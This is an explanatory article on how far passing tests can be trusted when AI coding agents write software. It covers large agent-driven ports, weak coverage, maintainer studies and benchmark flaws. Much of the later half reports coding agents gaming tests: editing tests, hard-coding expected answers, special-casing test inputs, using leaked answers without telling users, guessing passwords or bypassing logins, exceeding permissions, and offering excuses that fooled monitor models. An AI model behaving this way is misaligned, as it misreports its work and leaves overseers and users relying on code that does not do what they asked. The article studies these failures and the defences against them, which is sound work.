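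GitHub promoted the port as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues built the connections to other programming languages and reviewed the work. Toub spent roughly three weeks of working time on the port and estimates that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) lists human review among the safeguards, but Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. The code arrived in 128 pull requests averaging more than 6,000 lines each, far too much to read every line carefully at that pace.

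The agents wrote Carlini's compiler from scratch, without internet access, rather than porting an existing one. But C compilers already existed, so the agents had published test suites, thousands of C programs to try theirs on, and GCC to compare it with. Their compiler built a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The project also came closest to an agent-only pipeline, since agents added their changes to the shared code without anyone reading them first. Carlini still kept watching for mistakes and writing new tests to catch them, so the "Almost" in the title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair.

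The compiler relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its programs ran slower than those GCC produced with optimizations turned off. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, so good test results had already failed to predict practical use. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the newer compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison's summary. Lattner concluded that AI is automating implementation, including rewrites and translation, and that this makes design and judgment more important.

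### What the old program cannot settle

Differential testing treats the old program's output as correct, even where the old program has a bug. If the billing company had ported its program before fixing the invoice date, the old Java version would have printed the year as 2026 for 31 December 2025, and the test would have flagged a correct new Python version as faulty. Similarly, Bun's filename-limit crash involved an indexing mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the higher limit had kept it from being triggered.

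A difference in behavior can also be an improvement. One of Bun's tests required an error message when Bun read a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version used less memory for this and read the file without an error, so the test failed. In such cases, someone has to decide whether the old behavior was a requirement or a limitation.

Much of what users depend on may not be obvious from the code. In *Making the migration affordable* (2026), Downie recalls porting a blogging program by hand and having to keep old web addresses working and let users log in with their existing passwords. A comparison of the old and new programs would catch failures like these only if someone included old addresses and accounts among the inputs. Engineer's Codex argues that an existing application suits agents because it serves as a specification, a statement of what the program should do,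 but adds that agents miss its hidden behavior.

This makes it risky to generalize from Bun to the aging systems of banks and governments. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticizes a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer, one month and a million lines of code, and calls it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernize such systems in months. Sumner's port beat that pace, adding just over a million lines in 11 days. But Bun had a thorough test suite and its original creator supervising the agents, and many old systems have neither. Companies are also more likely to write about ports that worked, so these accounts don't show how often such projects fail.

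A new feature usually has no earlier version to compare it with. The team has to make decisions such as how an interface should feel and whether a particular function needs to exist, according to Engineer's Codex. If the billing company wants to start offering late payers an installment plan, an agent can test whether the installments add up to the debt. But it can't use the old program to check how many installments to offer or what should happen when a customer misses one.

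## What a passing test suite leaves unchecked

Suppose the billing company has settled how its installment plan will work. Customers pay off a debt in equal monthly amounts, and some of them may skip the first month. A coding agent writes the calculation in five lines of Python:

```python
def installment(debt, months, skip_first):
    if skip_first:
        months = months - 1
    payment = debt / months
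    return round(payment, 2)
```

The agent adds two tests, and both pass. The first checks that a debt of 1,200 over six months gives payments of 200. The second checks that the same debt over seven months, with the first month skipped, also gives payments of 200. The second test runs every line of the function, so line coverage (the share of lines that run during the tests) is 100%. Together, the tests also cover both outcomes of the "if".

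The function still has two faults. If a customer chooses a one-month plan and skips the first month, no months are left to pay in, so the program divides by zero and crashes. The function also splits a debt of 100 over three months into three payments of 33.33, which leaves one cent unpaid. The tests missed both faults because the agent happened to choose numbers that don't trigger them.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra stated around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A failed test proves that something is wrong in either the code or the test, while a passing test covers only the inputs it used.

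Coverage also counts lines that ran, whether or not anything checked the result. A test that called the installment function and ignored the answer would also reach 100% coverage. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by coding agents and found that 80.2% contained a weak explicit check or none. Banik sorted the changes by their syntax, so the count could include edits to the setup of a test whose good checks are elsewhere in the file. Teams can find out whether their tests would detect a fault by deliberately adding faults to the code, a method called mutation testing.

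### Properties that tests seldom cover

A test for the one-month plan is quick to write once someone thinks of that case. Requirements that nobody has written down are harder to test for. Suppose every other program at the billing company sends amounts to the accounting system in whole cents. The new function returns 33.33 and passes a test that checks for 33.33, but the accounting system needs 3333. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists unstated constraints, users' intentions and the long-term consequences of a change among the things that coding agents still handle badly. Cognition bases this on its experience building and deploying Devin, the coding agent it sells.

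Security is hard to test because nobody can list every request a program should refuse. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent's change that was meant to speed up a permission check. The change also altered the permissions, so that queries containing wildcards began to match operations that a role had only inherited from another role. The change's tests included no such query, and the project merged the change.

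Scanners can find some security problems without running the code. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) applied one called Bandit to pull requests from five coding agents. All were refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. In 4.7% of the files, Bandit found more problems after the change than before, though most were risky coding practices rather than serious vulnerabilities. Projects merged 27 pull requests that introduced problems that Bandit flagged.

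Concurrency, where several things happen at once, causes faults that appear only with unlucky timing. If a customer owes 300 and two payments of 100 arrive at the same moment, two servers may both read the balance as 300, subtract 100 and save 200, so one payment disappears. A test that makes one payment after the other will always pass. Even a test that makes both at once may rarely trigger the fault. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 tries, a test that makes 1,000 tries has about a 90% chance of missing it.

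Readable code matters to the next person or agent who changes it, but the computer runs clear and confusing code alike. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example from Cognition's benchmark, for which maintainers of open-source projects set the tasks and standards. One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the merge.

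Linters catch the simpler style faults. Almukhtar and colleagues also ran Pylint, a linter for Python, and it reported more problems than before in 24.17% of the files, mostly things like long lines. Projects merged 129 pull requests that had introduced new problems.

Finally, a change can be correct but unwanted. GitButler, a program for managing code, looked up a user's name and email address twice for every branch it displayed. Copilot wrote a service to store them for 30 seconds, in 188 lines across five files, with a test to confirm that a second request used the stored data. Qi and colleagues report that the maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because GitButler's query system already had caching built in.

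Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined why projects had not merged 600 pull requests by agents. Of the 562 they could still open, 228 had closed without any meaningful human response. Of the other 334, 142 duplicated work in another pull request and 24 added features that the maintainers did not want, together about half. Failed builds and tests account for 99.

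Reviewers seem to be aware of these limits. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked them how willing they would be to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed CI. For every type of change, more respondents rated an AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The difference was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactorings (146 lower, 21 higher). Existing tests are good at checking that a refactoring leaves behavior alone, but they do not measure whether it improves the structure of the code, which is its purpose.

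### Speed fixes that were merged and then measured

Speed fixes offer a way to measure how much passing tests can miss. The old code already gives the right answers, only slowly, so the ordinary tests should pass before and after the fix, even if the fix does nothing. OpenAI's Codex submitted one such fix to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays sound in web pages. The code was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming would not require recalculating it. The library's owner merged the 19 lines after four minutes. Qi and colleagues noticed that the new code checks whether stored data belongs to the current recording but never saves which recording the data came from, so it still repeats the calculation every time it draws decoded audio.

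One study covered 1,262 speed and memory fixes that six coding agents had submitted to public projects by October 2025. Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Maintainers don't seem to have given the tests much weight. Of the fixes they had accepted or rejected, they merged 55% of those with test changes and 58% of those without.

Some performance tests are too lenient to be useful. For a web development tool called Rsbuild, Copilot added a test that allows 100 milliseconds for a job the old code did in about 41 microseconds. The code could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

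Qi and colleagues then rebuilt 30 merged fixes that had come with test changes. They ran the old and new versions 12 times each on workloads of three sizes, and judged the fixes by the results on the largest. They counted a fix as delivered only if it reduced median resource use by at least 5%, the difference was too large to attribute to chance, and the reduction met any figure claimed in the pull request.

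| Result on the largest workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than the pull request claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Worse than before | 3 |

The tests that came with the fixes could not have distinguished these groups. In 28 cases the tests also ran on the old code, and in 17 of those they passed on it without any changes, so passing them did not show whether the fix worked. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance.

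Fixes with full test coverage did no better either. In ten of the 30 fixes, the tests ran every changed line that mattered for performance, and eight of those ten fell short of the standard, compared with four of the other 20. This does not mean that coverage does harm, because the fully covered fixes were mostly edits of one to five lines, and such small gains often vanish when the system that runs the code already optimizes it.

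Qi and colleagues also looked for unintended changes in behavior. They generated tests for the changed lines, ran them on the old and new versions, and compared the outputs. The outputs differed for 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless. In the other 14, the merged code changed the program's behavior in a way the pull request's description did not mention, and its tests did not include the inputs that revealed the change.

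Ten of those 14 fixes failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. One was in a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. After the fix, a blocked client could get through when more than 1,024 clients were active. Another fix replaced a one-by-one search through a list of keys with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new search was 9% slower on the four keys in the pull request's test and 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but it could fail to find a key if keys had been added in descending order. The project later fixed that bug.

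Qi and colleagues chose 30 fixes that they could build and run in isolation, without a network or database, rather than a random sample. This favors small fixes, whose gains vanish most easily, so the share of merged speed fixes that fail to deliver may be lower in general. The study shows more reliably that neither the merge nor the accompanying tests could be taken as evidence that a fix worked.

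### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often ordinary bug fixes that pass their tests are good enough to merge. The study was based on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from Python projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

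The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes that people had written and their projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written which patch. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Some of the rejections reflect differences of taste. On average, the maintainers judged the human fixes to be about 90% of the way to something they could merge.

METR treats the 68% acceptance rate for human fixes as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers, so if they accepted 34% of a model's patches, METR would report 50%. The models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their automated test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. Those figures imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, nearly three-fifths of the rate for human fixes. METR says that even after the adjustment, roughly half of the test-passing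 patches would not be merged.

The adjustment depends on only 47 fixes, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in that baseline. By a rough calculation, a sample of this size is compatible with a true acceptance rate from 55% to 81%. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%. The gap is probably real, but 24.2 points is too precise an estimate of its size.

The maintainers said they rejected some patches mainly because they did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own, some because they broke other code, and some because they were of poor quality, for example too wordy or not up to the project's standards. Only patches in the first two groups are false passes, so the study does not show that half of the test-passing patches were wrong.

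The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to do the basic job. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when METR used the tests to judge success and about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are less stable because most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate.

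Several features of the study limit how far it applies to an agent-only pipeline. The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas the agent that fixed the invoice date corrected its work after a review. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without CI, because it no longer ran on the old versions of the code, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes. METR also asked them not to penalize patches for missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is more than a year old.

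Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models. Cognition's FrontierCode comes closest. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped Lu and colleagues write the 150 tasks in its first version, and the criteria a change would have to meet before the maintainers would merge it. Tests check the code's behavior, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers" scores zero.

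In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 of FrontierCode and 45.5% on version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and 42.8%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the score is a weighted total of the criteria that a solution meets, and Cognition separately reports the share of solutions that pass. No maintainer reads the individual solutions, so the scores are not merge rates. They suggest that the gap METR found has not closed, but they come from Cognition, which sells a coding agent and has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is still open.

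### Tests that reject right answers and tests that accept wrong ones

METR also checked for the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid fix. The 31 failed patches covered 27 bugs, and the benchmark's tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of them. OpenAI found this error to be much more common when it audited another well-known benchmark.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI later withdrew this advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Experienced software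 engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Some of the tests required details that the task description had not mentioned, so a solution could do everything asked and still fail. Lu and colleagues give the example of a test that checks for a particular function name or the exact wording of an error message. In other tasks, the description left out a requirement that the tests enforced, or pointed toward the wrong behavior. All of these faults make models look worse than they are, so OpenAI, which sells such models, has an interest in finding them.

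Other tests were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI agents in 4.1%, the largest disagreement between them. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong solution that passes the tests doesn't produce such a record.

The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must also be passing some broken ones. They may have guessed requirements that the descriptions left out, benefited from lenient tests, or seen the original fixes during training.

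Strict and lenient tests cause different problems in a pipeline. In the earlier invented example, the tests passed 98% of the 700 right changes and 20% of the 300 wrong ones. The table shows what happens if stricter tests pass only 80% of the right changes, or if more lenient tests pass 40% of the wrong ones.

| Tests (invented figures, 1,000 changes) | Right but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Share of accepted changes that are right |
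|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 14 | 60 | 92% |
| Too strict | 140 | 60 | 90% |
| Too lenient | 14 | 120 | 85% |

The strict tests reject ten times as many good changes as before, but they barely affect how much the team can trust a pass. The problem also gets noticed, because a coding agent gets stuck or someone asks why a good change keeps failing. The agent may still alter correct code to satisfy a faulty test, though. The lenient tests double the number of wrong changes that get through, and CI looks the same as before. If no person reads the changes, the team may not find out until the software fails.

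Lu and colleagues check each task's grading in two ways before they accept the task into FrontierCode. First, the maintainer who wrote the task acts like a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. The maintainer then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, to see whether the grading rejects it.

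## When the coding agent writes or games the tests

The maintainers who set FrontierCode's tasks write tests for other people's code, but in the installment example, one agent wrote both the function and its tests. If it misunderstood the request, its tests will check for the same wrong answers that its code gives. It may also have made the tests pass without doing the work, for example by weakening a test or hard-coding the expected answers for the test inputs. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

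### One misreading in two places

The billing company wrote in its request that some customers may skip the first month. The agent took this to mean that a seven-month plan with a skipped month has six payments. If the company instead meant that the customer starts a month late and still makes all seven payments, each payment on a debt of 1,200 should be about 171.43, but the function returns 200. The agent's test also checks for 200, because the agent calculated the expected value from the same reading, so the test passes in CI.

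The test keeps causing harm after the merge. If another agent corrects the function, the test fails in CI, and an agent that trusts the suite would put the mistake back.

If an agent bases its code and its tests on the same misreading of a task, fifty more tests based on that misreading would also pass. In *FeatureArc*, passing the agent's own tests was a very weak predictor of passing the held-out tests. Shared misreadings could explain this result, but so could tests that miss difficult cases.

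In the earlier invented example, wrong changes passed 20% of the time and a pass raised confidence from 70% to 92%. If wrong changes pass 80% of the time instead, 240 of the 300 get through, along with 686 of the 700 right ones. A pass then raises confidence only to 686 ÷ 926, or 74%.

Shared misreadings can produce a rate that high even when the tests catch most other mistakes. Suppose the tests still pass only 20% of changes with ordinary mistakes, but pass every change based on the same misreading as the tests. If a fraction *s* of the wrong changes comes from a shared misreading, wrong changes pass at a rate of *s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*).

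| Wrong changes that rest on a shared misreading (invented figures) | Wrong changes that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 92% |
| a quarter | 40% | 85% |
| half | 60% | 79% |
| three-quarters | 80% | 74% |

Gaming affects the calculation in the same way, since a gamed test also passes a wrong change.

### Why training on test results can encourage gaming

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual setup for coding. The model gets a bug report and the repository as it stood before someone fixed the bug, and it earns a reward if its version passes hidden tests. No person has to judge the attempts, so developers can run huge numbers of them. But the reward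 depends only on the tests, so training reinforces a trick that passes them just as it reinforces a real fix.

Training on hard tasks is the most likely to teach a model to use shortcuts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task, 90 of them honest and ten using a shortcut that works nine times out of ten. If the task is easy and honest attempts also succeed nine times out of ten, the model earns 81 rewards for honest work and nine for the shortcut. If the task is hard and honest attempts succeed one time in ten, it earns nine rewards for each, so the shortcut gets half the rewards despite being used in only a tenth of the attempts.

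Developers have found training tasks that reward the wrong behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tasks in which the model had to operate a computer through its screen. Some opened on a login page without supplying a password, so the model could earn the reward only by guessing one or bypassing the login. In a separate test with no such flaw in its training data, every Claude model Anthropic tried guessed at passwords in every run. Anthropic then audited its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded hacking or made it possible, and removed those from later training until it could improve them. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models, which were not capable enough to find the tricks.

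Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compares how often different models game their tasks. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without first being shown worked examples. Thaman found a rate of only 0.6% without reinforcement learning, according to a summary by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) in *SpecBench*. The Claude models had also gone through reinforcement learning, so it does not inevitably lead to gaming. Gaming appears to be difficult to remove, though, and Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, who deliberately trained a model on tasks that it could game, expect removing it to get harder as models become more capable.

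A pipeline can also favor gaming without any training, by keeping whichever program scores best. In one SpecBench run, an agent had to write a C compiler, and a search program chose among its attempts by their scores on the visible tests. An early attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a held-out set. The search program chose a later attempt, which was a table of stored answers to the visible tests rather than a compiler. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

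### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Results on an ordinary benchmark don't show whether a model passed honestly or gamed the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this by making honest passes impossible. They had a model alter the tests for 349 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 programming puzzles from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, so that the tests contradicted the task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests expect two different answers to the same question.

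The agents could read and edit the tests, and they received feedback on each submission. Their instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent that followed these instructions would therefore score zero.

GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on real bugs and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the conflicting bug tasks mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that detected the tests' inputs and handled them differently.

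The 76% may overstate deliberate gaming. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original human fix failed each altered test, which shows that the tests conflict with the fix but not necessarily with the bug report. Bug reports often omit details, so an agent might reasonably treat the altered value as a requirement missing from the report. Puzzle descriptions are usually more exact, which may partly explain the much lower rate on puzzles. The 54% is more convincing evidence of gaming because those tests require two different answers to the same question, which no program can legitimately give.

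Even a close reading of the agent's work may not show whether it misunderstood or cheated. One task was to stop Django, a tool for building websites, from using two outdated option names. The altered test required the old name to take priority when a user supplied both it and its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. A second model, used to check for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Opus had invented the excuse or believed it. Across the tasks based on real bugs, their monitor models caught 42% to 65% of the gamed passes.

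### Rates for newer models

All the models tested in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old. Anthropic has since run a similar test, using coding problems that have no honest solution. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 45.0%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview.

The widest comparison of 2026 models comes from Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models read the records of 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected its score. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro.

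| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The recent fall in the violation rate seems to be real. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, so Luo and colleagues also compared the two on only the 36 tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 still committed violations on 67% of them. Of the 13 excluded tasks, Fable 5 had passed 12 by a violation. A model that stops cheating on tasks it can't solve will fail them, which lowers its benchmark score.

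These percentages depend heavily on the benchmark and the setup. Luo and colleagues report no rate above 13% for these model families on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line. The runs also differed in how much of the repository's history and the internet the agents could reach. That access matters because in many of the SWE-Bench Pro violations, the agent found the official fix in history that the benchmark's builders had left in the repository by mistake. The submitted code may then be good, and in a company's own repository, the team might want the agent to reuse a fix from another branch. The rates are better evidence of what a model will do to pass than of how often its code is wrong.

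OpenAI's own testing also suggests that GPT-6 Astra is more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases, and Astra never did. Exceeding permissions is related to gaming tests but is not the same thing.

Anthropic's figures suggest that attempts to cheat remain common even where they are rarely rewarded. Anthropic used a model to look for training episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task. On a large group of coding tasks, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with its recent predecessors, Anthropic found attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Anthropic also gave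 its models coding tasks with the answer left somewhere in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the answer without telling the user.

Gui removed the answers by cutting off internet access and deleting all later versions of the code, then gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large projects. Nearly every model still looked for the fix, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment can't show where the habit came from. Some of the behavior counted as searching may also have been innocent, because the most serious category includes listing a computer's installed libraries, which programmers do for many ordinary reasons.

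In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, agents were more likely to game the altered version of a task if the original had been easy. The two findings may be compatible. In Gui's experiment, a hard task gave the agent more reason to look for a way around the work. In *ImpossibleBench*, every task was impossible, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that even cheating on a complicated bug takes some understanding of the code.

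A team can't assume that a model that rarely cheats on one of these tests will also rarely cheat in the team's own pipeline. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text games and found that how often a model took one kind of opportunity did not predict how often it took another.

### Instructions and a way to give up

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's rate of gaming the conflicting puzzles fell from 92% to 1% when a strict prompt told agents to stop if they found a faulty test. On the conflicting tasks based on real bugs, a similar change reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, where the rate of gaming was more than half, and a prompt about producing valid results lowered it by just 6.2 percentage points.

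Letting the agent give up worked better for some models. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person, and GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests on the conflicting bug tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. In an agent-only pipeline, someone still has to handle the flagged tasks, or the team has to accept that some will go unfinished.

### Tests the agent cannot edit or see

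A CI server can run its own copy of the tests and ignore any edits by the coding agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, it worked best on models that gamed tasks mainly by editing tests, such as Opus 4.1. It didn't stop agents from writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. This method is easiest to apply to existing tests like Bun's, because somebody still has to write the tests for a new feature.

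Hiding the tests reduced passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, because an agent can't aim at an expected value it doesn't know. But the agents also fixed fewer bugs on the original benchmark, since they lost the feedback that helps them find their mistakes. Teams can get some of both benefits by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and holding out another for the merge decision.

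In the invented example where 80% of wrong changes pass the visible tests, 686 right and 240 wrong changes reach the held-out tests. If those tests pass 98% of right changes and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of how the change did on the visible tests, about 672 right and 48 wrong changes remain. Confidence that a passing change is right rises from 74% to 93%. The gain is smaller if both sets of tests share a misreading.

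The held-out tests also have to stay hidden from the agent. If the agent sees which ones failed in CI and can try again, each round reveals a little more about them. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary bugs from 80% to 83%, but also raised gaming of the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

SpecBench measures how much held-out tests can add to visible ones. Its 30 tasks range from writing a program that reads a simple data format to writing a complete operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would require both in one query. The task description already requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both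 sets.

Zhao and colleagues ran coding agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models. Nearly all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, whatever the quality of their programs. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones. The largest gap between visible and held-out scores was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

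Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but they found that deliberate tricks like the compiler's table of answers were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Held-out tests are therefore useful even when an agent never cheats.

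The C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote in early 2026 did fairly well on this benchmark, scoring 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones. It compiled almost all valid programs correctly, but it also accepted many invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The large GCC test suite that the project had relied on contains valid programs, so passing it could not show whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

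Showing the agent more of the combined tests had mixed results. On a database task, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9, but there were only 11 held-out tests, so 9 points is a single test. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can cheat if it can find the answers elsewhere. Luo and colleagues repaired benchmark tasks that agents had exploited, and found that blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available by another route. They therefore ran new attempts after each repair. With the final repairs in place, none of those attempts reached the protected answers, and the judges found every pass legitimate.

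### Where better tests can come from

A separate agent can write the tests from the request without seeing the code. This keeps it from copying the code's mistakes, but it can still misread the request in the same way as the coding agent. If told that customers "may skip the first month", it might well decide, as the coding agent did, that they make one fewer payment. The experiment by Tao and colleagues suggests that separation alone does little, since supplied tests helped their repair agent only when they came from a better source than its own base model. Whether using a different model would help depends partly on how often the two models make the same mistake.

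The company could remove the ambiguity by adding an example to the request: "A seven-month plan for 1,200 that starts a month late has seven payments of about 171.43." The expected value would then come from the people who know what they want. Adding the example takes a minute, but someone first has to notice that the request has two readings.

Property-based testing replaces individual expected answers with a rule that must hold for many generated inputs. A natural rule for the installment plan is that the payments add up to the debt. A program generates random debts and plan lengths and checks the rule on each, and it would soon find a case like 100 split over three months, where the payments fall one cent short. It would probably also find the crash on a one-month plan with the first month skipped. If the plans run from one to 24 months and half of them skip the first month, one in 48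 triggers the crash, so 100 random plans have an 88% chance of including at least one that does.

Because the inputs change on every run, an agent also gains nothing by storing the expected answers, although an agent that can edit the rule can still weaken it. The rule can't catch the misreading, because once the agent has fixed the rounding, six payments and seven payments both add up to 1,200. Catching it takes a rule about the number of payments, and an agent that has misunderstood the request would write the wrong one.

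Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch faults deliberately added to the code. In the installment function, a faulty version (a "mutant") that subtracts two months instead of one makes the agent's second test fail. A mutant that rounds payments to whole units passes both tests, because the only payment they check is exactly 200, so the suite needs a test with a payment that includes cents. Mutation testing also exposes tests that an agent has weakened until they accept anything, since every mutant passes them.

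When the agent's code and tests share a misreading, however, mutation testing can reward the wrong tests. One possible mutant deletes the line that subtracts a month. The function then returns 171.43 for the seven-month plan, which is what the company wanted. The agent's test expects 200 and fails, and the mutation tool counts this as a caught fault.

### StrongDM's Software Factory

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who has access to what, has tried to build a whole process on such remedies. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team that started in July 2025 under rules that barred people from writing or reviewing code. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, is on the team. People describe what the software should do, and agents write, run and revise it until it meets the description.

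The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to game them. Some wrote functions that just returned "true", which satisfied a narrow test. McCarthy concluded that tests stored with the code are unsafe, because an agent can rewrite either to suit the other.

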